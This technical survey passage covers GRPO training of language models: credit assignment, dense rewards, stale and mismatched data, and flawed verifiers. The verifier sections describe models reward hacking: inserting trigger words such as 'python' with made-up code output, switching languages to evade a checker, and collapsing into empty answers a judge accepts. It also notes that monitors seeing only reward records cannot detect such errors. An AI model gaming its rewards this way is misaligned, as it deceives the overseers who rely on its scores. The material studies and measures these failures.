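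Reward variance is a poor basis for choosing prompts when it comes from chance. On FrozenLake, the advantage of filtering by variance disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were random. The filter also has little basis for choosing between prompts when they all have similar variance. In one such FrozenLake run with GRPO, filtering lowered the success rate by 5 points.

### When final outcomes cannot rank the attempts

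No filter can find a signal in a batch where the attempts in each group all succeed or all fail, and long tasks produce many such groups. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, with eight attempts at each bug. In 43.8% of the groups, either all eight attempts fixed the bug or none did.

*Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with a model that works by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers chose only tasks that the starting model solved sometimes but not always. Training with GRPO improved the model at first, but then its reward declined, and the gradient was exactly zero on 43 of the last 45 updates.

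Each update used four tasks with eight attempts each, and the objective had no entropy bonus or drift penalty. A gradient of exactly zero therefore almost certainly means that, within each of the four groups, all eight attempts received the same reward. For this to happen in 43 of 45 updates, about 99% of groups would need identical rewards, assuming the groups were independent. The low reward suggests that in most of these groups every attempt failed. As in Aphale and Liu's experiment, missing advantages can't explain how the decline began, but here they would have kept the model from recovering.

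### Which action earned the reward

Even when outcomes differ, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every action in an attempt, so it rewards the useless actions in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. Long tasks contain many of both. Li and colleagues describe a successful attempt at scheduling a meeting in which the agent wrote a calendar file, read it back, deleted it and later wrote the version that passed. GRPO gives all of these commands an advantage of +1.00, including those that created and deleted the discarded file.

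Irrelevant commands should appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their effects cancel out over many attempts, but in a single batch they add noise. If one command in 50 decides the outcome, and all 50 contribute independent gradients of similar size, the noise is about seven times (√50) what it would be if training updated only the decisive command. Reducing the noise to that level by averaging would take about 50 times as many attempts.

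Li and colleagues' method, DepGPO, uses records of which files each command read and wrote. It works backwards from the files that the verifier inspects to find the commands that contributed to them. A command that writes a file gets credit for the fraction of its lines that reached an inspected file, directly or through later commands. A command that only reads information gets credit if a useful write later relied on its output, and the credit halves with each link in the chain. DepGPO then multiplies the attempt's advantage by each command's credit, scaled so that the average over tokens stays the same.

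Li and colleagues tested models of two sizes, each trained on one of two task collections, SETA and TMAX. The table gives success rates in percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. GiGPO and GraphGPO also assign credit to individual steps, but by comparing or linking the states the agent passes through.

| Method | 9B, SETA | 9B, TMAX | 27B, SETA | 27B, TMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
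| Before reinforcement learning | 15.3 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| GRPO | 11.1 | 14.9 | 25.1 | 23.8 |
| GiGPO | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| GraphGPO | 10.8 | 10.6 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| DepGPO | 25.2 | 20.5 | 37.8 | 35.1 |

Step-level credit isn't enough by itself, since GiGPO and GraphGPO left every model worse than before. GiGPO relies on different attempts passing through the same state, which rarely happens in a terminal. In two tasks that Li and colleagues examined, only 4 of 25 states recurred.

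DepGPO did much better, but tracing files back to the verifier explains only part of its lead. The smaller model trained on SETA still scored 18.7% when every write got full credit, whether or not it reached an inspected file. That score is more than halfway from GRPO's to DepGPO's. The reported error ranges cover only repeated tests of the same trained model, so it's unclear how much results would vary between training runs.

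The weights can also misplace blame. In one failed attempt, a script miscounted the tokens in a dataset, and the next command copied the number into the answer file. The script got a credit of 0.5 and the copying command got 1, so the penalty per token was twice as large for the copying command, even though the error came from the script.

DepGPO multiplies advantages by weights, so it can't restore a signal to groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, where every advantage is zero. But its gradients stayed above zero late in training, probably because the model kept succeeding on some attempts. *TRCA* (2026) adds separate scores for individual steps, which can distinguish attempts even when their final outcomes are the same.

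### Whether denser rewards help

Yao and colleagues replaced the final outcome with an earlier judgement. Their method stops each attempt after 40 steps, and a language model scores it against criteria specific to the bug. A stronger model wrote the criteria beforehand by comparing earlier attempts with known outcomes. In 83.3% of the groups of attempts with identical final outcomes, the scores differed enough to train on.

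The trained model fixed 51.6% of the test bugs, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts and 44.5% before training. Training also used 52.7% fewer tokens, including the judge's. In a fairer comparison, Yao and colleagues used the final test results as the reward but updated the model only on the first 40 steps. That model fixed 49.8%, so the new reward added just under two points. The gain may not come from the reward's density alone, because the criteria also brought in knowledge from a stronger model.

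The extra signal was also inaccurate. When two attempts had different final outcomes, the judge ranked the better one higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disagreement is natural, since the judge sees only the first 40 steps. When all the outcomes are the same, they can't be used to check the judge's ranking.

The method doesn't solve credit assignment either, because all 40 steps in an attempt still get the same advantage. The judge also couldn't easily score individual steps. In a separate test, its average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100 on the same set of attempts, so it was largely rewarding length.

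A denser reward helps most when the original reward is never earned. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering run, with four attempts per question, in which no answer earned the exact-match reward for several hundred steps. With credit for overlapping words, the average reward reached 0.23 by step 5.

Rewards for intermediate steps, called dense rewards, help less when the final reward already provides some signal. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared them with ordinary GRPO. In one training recipe, training with dense rewards scored 1.5 points higher after the same number of updates. In a larger comparison with 14 pairs of runs, the two methods were equivalent to within 3 points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense-reward setting in a 43-run search beat the average gain from final rewards alone.

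Step rewards can even give a failed attempt more points than a successful one. The scheme in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) gives 1 point for each approved step, up to 30, and 10 for completing the task. An agent that finishes in five approved steps earns 15 points, while one that takes 20 approved steps and never finishes earns 20.

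## When the data come from an older or slightly different model

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote the answers it learns from. In most large runs this is only approximately true. The answers may come from an older version of the model, a gap that researchers call staleness. They also come from different software, which computes slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, separate the two gaps by factoring each token's importance ratio:

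π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

Here μ is a probability from the generation software, π is a probability from the training software, and "old" and "new" refer to the parameters. The first factor measures the numerical mismatch and the second measures the staleness. Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the training software gives it 0.51 with the same parameters and 0.561 after a few updates. The factors are then 1.02 and 1.10, and their product, the ratio, is 1.122.

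### Where the gaps come from

Some staleness arises whenever a model makes several updates from one batch. Asynchronous training adds more, because the model is updated while answers are still being generated instead of waiting for the longest ones to finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into updates made while the model is still writing an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits in a queue. One batch can therefore mix answers of several ages. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that discarding late answers can favour short ones.

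Numerical mismatch occurs even without any delay. Generation software produces one token at a time, while training software processes the whole answer in parallel. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders, and at limited precision the order affects the rounding. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generation software continued the words "The problem states" with "that", but the training software gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

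### How small differences compound

An importance ratio gives more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the old one was. An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. The table shows this product for a 1,000-token answer in which every token has the same ratio.

| Ratio per token | Ratio for the whole answer | 1 + sum of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
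| 1.001 | 2.717 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 20,959 | 11 |

If the current policy makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 0.1% more probable than the model that generated it did, the whole answer is 2.7 times as probable under the current policy. If the difference is 1% per token, the answer is about 21,000 times as probable.

In a real answer, some of the differences are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation s, the average squared ratio for a whole answer of T tokens is about e^(s²T). The average ratio is still 1, so the correction is right on average, but a few answers get most of the weight. A thousand answers of 1,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 905 fresh ones at s = 0.01, 82 at s = 0.05, and less than one at s = 0.1.

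The same problem exists without these assumptions. Let w be the ratio for a whole answer, and let KL be the average of log w over answers from the current policy, a standard measure of how far the two policies have diverged. Then

E_old[w²] = E_new[w] ≥ e^KL

so the noise grows at least exponentially with the divergence.

Developers therefore limit large ratios. Truncation replaces any ratio above a cap with the cap, while masking gives answers with such ratios a weight of zero. With s = 0.05 and a cap of 3, masking would remove 7% of the 1,000-token answers, but those answers have 54% of the total weight. Masking would therefore reduce the noise but also remove more than half the signal, and the remaining answers would be skewed toward those that were more likely under the old policy.

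GRPO's clipping also loses signal, because tokens that have passed their limit drop out of the remaining updates from that batch, however useful they were. On Qwen3-1.7B, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a much lower signal-to-noise ratio in GRPO's gradients than in supervised fine-tuning's. The paper lists importance ratios and clipping among the causes, but the measurement doesn't separate their effects from the effect of having only one reward per answer.

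### Collapse from rounding

Most developers train language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range with little precision. After 1, the next number it can represent is 1.0078. An older format, FP16, covers a narrower range more precisely, and its next number after 1 is 1.00098. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switched both generation and training to FP16, using a standard rescaling step to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. This made the mismatch between generation and training, measured over whole answers, about 24 times smaller.

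They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 MATH problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. With a sound training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training systems.

| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
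| GRPO with truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with masked whole-answer ratios | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with whole-answer ratios | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. BF16 training also failed on other models. It became unstable after about 150 steps on OctoThinker-3B, a Llama-based model, and collapsed after about 600 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when only a small add-on was trained. The matching FP16 runs continued normally. On Qwen3-14B-Base, reward rose much faster with FP16 than with BF16.

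Qi and colleagues attribute the masked method's lower peak to a deployment gap, meaning that training improves the model as the training software computes it, but users run it on the generation software. Masking also discards answers and slows learning, so the four-point difference may have another cause.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides better evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse. Its experiments use VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. The first experiments made one update per batch, which removed staleness. The models included Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. With ordinary generation software, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas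 with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753.

In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward declined whether the old probabilities in the ratio came from the training software or the generation software. When the training software recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero. When they came from the generation software, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact it stayed at about 0.93. In ten early updates, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The absence of such changes under VeXact is surprising, because tokens share parameters and an update would normally move some of them the wrong way.

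*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch grows during training along with the noise in the gradient, rather than being a fixed property of the number format. Its remedy, lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, also stabilized training and reduced the mismatch. The two accounts are compatible if mismatch leads to bad updates that in turn increase the mismatch, since removing either would then break the cycle. Qi and colleagues did see the mismatch grow before each collapse.

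### Correcting tokens or whole answers

Whole-answer ratios are noisy, so most algorithms multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. Zheng and colleagues justify this as an approximation. If the ratio of token t is 1 + δₜ, then

∏(1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σδₜ

as long as products such as δ₁δ₂ are negligible. Differentiating the right-hand side gives the token-level update. The last column of the first table shows where this works. The approximation is accurate for differences of 0.01% per token, too low by a quarter at 0.1%, and useless at 1%.

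Experiments with the token-level correction used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, generating answers with 8-bit numbers and training in BF16 to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, the corrected policy gradient was the most stable method. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed and entropy fell sharply. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered performance.

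The token-level correction failed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, but those runs made four updates per batch, so the data were also stale. The updates were noisier too, because each used 128 answers, compared with 1,024 in the Qwen experiments.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of correction on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests, over three seeds.

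| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratios | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token ratios, fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Whole-answer ratios, fixed cap | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Neither tokens nor whole answers had a consistent advantage. Unlike in the earlier results, FP16 hardly helped, perhaps because the answers were short. They averaged about 128 tokens in one sample from these experiments, which leaves little room for differences to compound. Even uncorrected training improved all three models.

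The best method, CIS, caps a token's ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is its probability. The reason for this form is that the mismatch shifts a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount ε that hardly depends on p. The ratio is then

p + (1 − p)e^ε

With ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.006 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens, for which large ratios are normal. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS did, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%.

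### When the two programs choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token, and the change affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues found that the two programs chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers on average and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation of the difference between their log-probabilities was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a model without experts. It was still 0.24 at positions where the two programs agreed on every expert, so the choice at the current token explains only part of the gap. Different choices at earlier tokens may explain some of the rest.

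Routing replay makes the training software reuse an earlier selection of experts. R2 reuses the experts that the router selected in the training software with the old parameters. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced R3, which reuses the experts selected during generation. Both methods bring the ratios closer to 1, but the update then optimizes the model using experts that its current router might no longer select.

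In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, whether R2 or R3 worked better depended on the number of updates per batch. With one update, R3 brought no improvement. R2 did better than R3 with two updates, but with four or eight, R3 did better and R2 couldn't keep training stable. Clipping was also necessary with more than one update per batch, even though it discards some of the signal. Once training was stable, peak performance was similar whatever the number of updates. *PR2* (2026) adds that the stored choices become outdated as the model changes, and proposes predicting the future choices instead.

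### How stale the data can be

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much delay ordinary GRPO can tolerate. They sent new parameters to the generation software once every S updates, and varied S and the learning rate. The table shows the number of updates before reward collapsed on MATH. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B gave identical results.

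| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. This product roughly measures how far the model can move before the generation software receives the updated weights, so a delay of 16 updates may cause collapse at one learning rate but not at another.

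When the collapse happened depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a run at a lower rate can look healthy for longer and still collapse. A low enough rate prevented collapse, at least for the length of the tests. With S = 32, the 3-billion-parameter model ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing at rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice as long as expected from the pattern in the table. Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, lasted twice as many updates as the Llama models at each rate that caused a collapse.

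The agreement in the table is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at multiples of S. With S = 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun at any earlier point. They also ran most settings with only one seed. They prove that the bias from stale data can't grow faster than the distance the model has moved, but they assume that the bias reinforces itself. Asynchronous systems with their own corrections, such as the one Khatri and colleagues used, may tolerate longer delays.

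Delay can also slow learning without causing a collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that Qwen3-8B progressed more slowly over the first 400 steps when training accepted older answers.

### Predictions that go out of date

Some algorithms use fewer rollouts by predicting the baseline from earlier results instead of averaging the rewards of a large group. The prediction becomes outdated as the model improves. Suppose the stored pass rate is 0.2 but the model's current pass rate is 0.8. A correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.8 instead of +0.2, and a wrong one gets −0.2 instead of −0.8.

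As with any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, the expected gradient stays correct, but the error adds noise. For a pass rate p and a baseline b, the average squared advantage is

p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

In the example this is 0.52, compared with 0.16 for an accurate baseline. If all the answers have gradients of similar size, an equally precise update requires about three times as many rollouts. The increase is larger when p is close to 1. At p = 0.99, a baseline of 0.5 makes the noise 25 times as large.

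Outdated predictions can bias training when they do more than set a baseline. PPO often uses predicted values in place of some of the later reward, so errors in the predictions change the direction of the update. An outdated pass rate can also lead to poor choices about which problems to train on. If the training program skips a problem because the model once failed every attempt at it, the program collects no new attempts that could correct the pass rate.

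*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) keeps a moving average of rewards for each cluster of similar prompts and blends it with the current group's average. The moving average gets more weight when its estimated error is small. That estimate accounts for how much past rewards varied and how many there were, but not for how much the policy has changed since. After a long run of failures, the average is close to zero and its estimated error is very small, even though the model may be starting to succeed. Despite this lag, the method averaged 51.7% on mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5% for GRPO.

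Frequent retraining can keep a predictor up to date. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predict the pass rate from the language model's activations with a linear formula, which they refit at every step on the newest answers and a store of recent ones. The model writes two answers per problem, and the baseline for each comes from the activations of the other, so it is independent of the answer it applies to. Every 40 steps, they compared the predictions with the results of eight fresh rollouts per problem, and the accuracy of the predictions stayed steady throughout training on Qwen3-4B. The trained model averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO and 56.4% for a version that used the other answer's reward as the baseline.

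## When the reward stops tracking correctness

A verifier may reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Some methods use no verifier and instead reward the model when its answers agree with each other. In one much-debated experiment, even random rewards improved a model's scores.

### How often verifiers are wrong

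*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, format or notation.

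Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some of the cases a program should handle. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong.

Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

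These rates can change as the model improves. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two kinds of error into one number:

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. J is TPR minus FPR. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. The rule-based checker on MATH-500 has a J of 0.90, and the judge has a J of 0.50.

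Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that the chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether it is correct. If the true pass rate is p, the verifier accepts a share FPR + Jp of all answers, where FPR is its false positive rate and J is its true positive rate minus FPR. Both rates are constant, so the gradient of this share is J∇p. When J is positive, random errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction. The expected update is zero when J = 0 and lowers the true pass rate when J is negative.

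This is still true even when most accepted answers are wrong. The table shows a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.8.

| True pass rate | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 92% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 31% |
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 3% |

On the hardest problem, 11 of every 12 rewarded answers are wrong. But the verifier is nine times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so on average training makes correct answers more likely. As the model improves, a smaller share of its rewarded answers are wrong.

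Verifier errors add noise to the updates. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J doubles the number of steps needed, which is about right for problems of medium difficulty, but the increase is much larger on hard problems. If all answers have gradients of similar size, the verifier in the table cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by about three-quarters at a pass rate of 1%, and an equally precise update needs about 15 times as many rollouts. At a pass rate of 50%, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

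To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed the unit tests' verdicts. The table gives average accuracy on 594 other problems over five runs. The untrained model scored 12.8%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
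| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning, but its size did not predict the speed well. At J = −0.1 the model should have deteriorated slowly, yet it lost almost all its ability, while J = 0.3 added only two or three points. One possible reason is that a failing model writes longer answers. Answers over the length limit score zero, even if they were on course to be correct, and this would lower J further.

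False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but their formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of the result. The start of training explains the difference better. At the initial pass rate of 12.8%, a verifier with only false negatives rejects nearly every answer, so its rewards vary little. Relative to this variation, its signal is 2.3 times as strong as that of the verifier with only false positives.

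Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result. Under their theory, this doesn't hold if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then converges to the point where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J means lower final accuracy. The experiment also leaves the question open, because it stopped after 1,410 updates with the noisy runs still behind.

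No single noise threshold applies to every model, either. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training pushed the model towards wrong answers on every reversed question, so what it learned from the other 60% must have carried over. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, despite a higher J of 0.4.

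### When accepted errors spread

Many verifier errors depend systematically on features of the answer, such as its format or wording, so the model can raise or lower the error rate by changing how it writes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when accepted errors take over. They assume that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct answer, and that the model follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Write g_G, g_H and g_N for the average of ∇log π over correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share q grows when

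(g_H − g_G)·(g_G − g_N) + q‖g_H − g_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative and increases with q, because accepted errors contribute more to the update when they are more common.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the wrong share grows only if it is already above one half. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for the correct answer, 20% for the accepted error and 40% for the rejected answer. The wrong share is one third, so it falls, and correctness approaches 100%. If the correct answer instead starts at 20% and the accepted error at 40%, total acceptance still rises from 60% toward 100%, but correctness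 eventually approaches zero.

The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so we can't tell from the rewards which is happening. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that if two definitions of correctness are both consistent with everything the verifier accepts and rejects, training produces the same records under either. A monitor that sees only those records can't distinguish the two definitions, and no correction based only on the records can guarantee to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. A person or another model might still spot the errors by reading the answers, but would need outside knowledge of what is correct.

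They demonstrated the problem with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only part of the output, and each prompt contained a misleading hint that passed this check. They first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted, the tipping point in the three-answer example. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

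Their remedy uses audits to check whether accepted answers are correct. It makes the errors found by the audits less likely, but removes the part of this correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. On the test, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The test was favourable because the model had begun with plenty of correct answers to return to.

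### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of verifier error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding flaws to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, with four rollouts per problem. With the flawless verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The percentages in the table come from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% for the matching run without flaws.

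| Planted flaw | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |

The models learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected answers in English, nearly every correct answer failed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified. A model can't avoid the false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, so it gets no signal from that subject.

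Systematic false positives caused learning to plateau. When the verifier accepted numbers that were close enough to the correct answer, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by step 50. In most groups, all the answers then received the same reward, which left no difference to learn from, and learning stopped.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models added "Certainly" to reasoning that was mostly correct, whereas with "python" they also wrote imitation code and made up its output.

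Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm.

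Some phrases stay harmless even though the flawed verifier gives the maximum reward to every answer that contains one. The likely reason is that the model seldom samples these phrases, so training has few chances to reinforce them before correct answers become common. Correct answers earn the same reward, so the phrases then lose their advantage.

An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but produced worse results, especially on OLMo, probably because the model learned to shift its answers toward that side.

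When a perfect verifier replaced the flawed one on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger. Once every answer contains the trigger, the flawed verifier gives all answers the same reward and stops affecting GRPO, so the model learns only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

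Models learn to exploit deliberately planted flaws more easily than many real ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. The errors that the tests accepted did not spread over 800 steps. Judge models have been more vulnerable. With one judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judge further prevented these collapses, but a new search still found inputs that it wrongly accepted.

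A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily produce a much better model. One verifier classified answers far better than a standard checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

For problems without a reference answer, researchers have tried using the model's own answers to set the reward. In majority voting, the model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for being confident.

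Measured by J, majority voting is a perfect verifier on some problems and worse than random on others. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are 12, 30% are 15 and the rest are scattered. If 12 is right, J is 1. If 15 is right, majority voting rejects every correct answer and accepts four-sevenths of the wrong ones, so J is −0.57.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as sharpening, because training makes the model more certain of what it already preferred. With a drift penalty of strength β, the optimal model for a fixed majority-vote reward has e^(1/β) times the original odds of giving the majority answer. At β = 1, this raises a 40% majority to 64%. Repeating the process from the new model raises it to 83%, and further repetitions bring it close to 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

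The convergence proof assumes that the majority never changes and that every update increases its share. The second assumption isn't enough, because the share could keep increasing but level off below 100%. The theorem's convergence rate is also the fastest the argument allows, since a real update goes only part of the way to the best response. Still, the calculation clearly shows the direction of the effect.

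In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems, training with a majority-vote reward at first matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. All five self-derived rewards that He and colleagues tested eventually failed in nearly all settings, and even the most stable settings they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

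The rewards failed in different ways. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting failed more gradually.

To see the sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for confidence. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its initial answer more probable.

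### Why the votes look accurate at first

Under majority voting, most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. At the start of one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, often few samples gave it, so most wrong answers differ from it and correctly get zero reward.

This protection disappears as the model sharpens. Suppose the most common answer to a question is wrong and makes up 20% of the samples, while the correct answer makes up 10%. The reward is wrong for those 30% and right for the other 70%. If the most common answer grows to 90% and the correct answer shrinks to 1%, the reward is right for only 9%. In the run where the majority answer was correct for 37% of questions, reward accuracy would fall from 92% to 37% if every group became unanimous, even if no majority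 answer changed.

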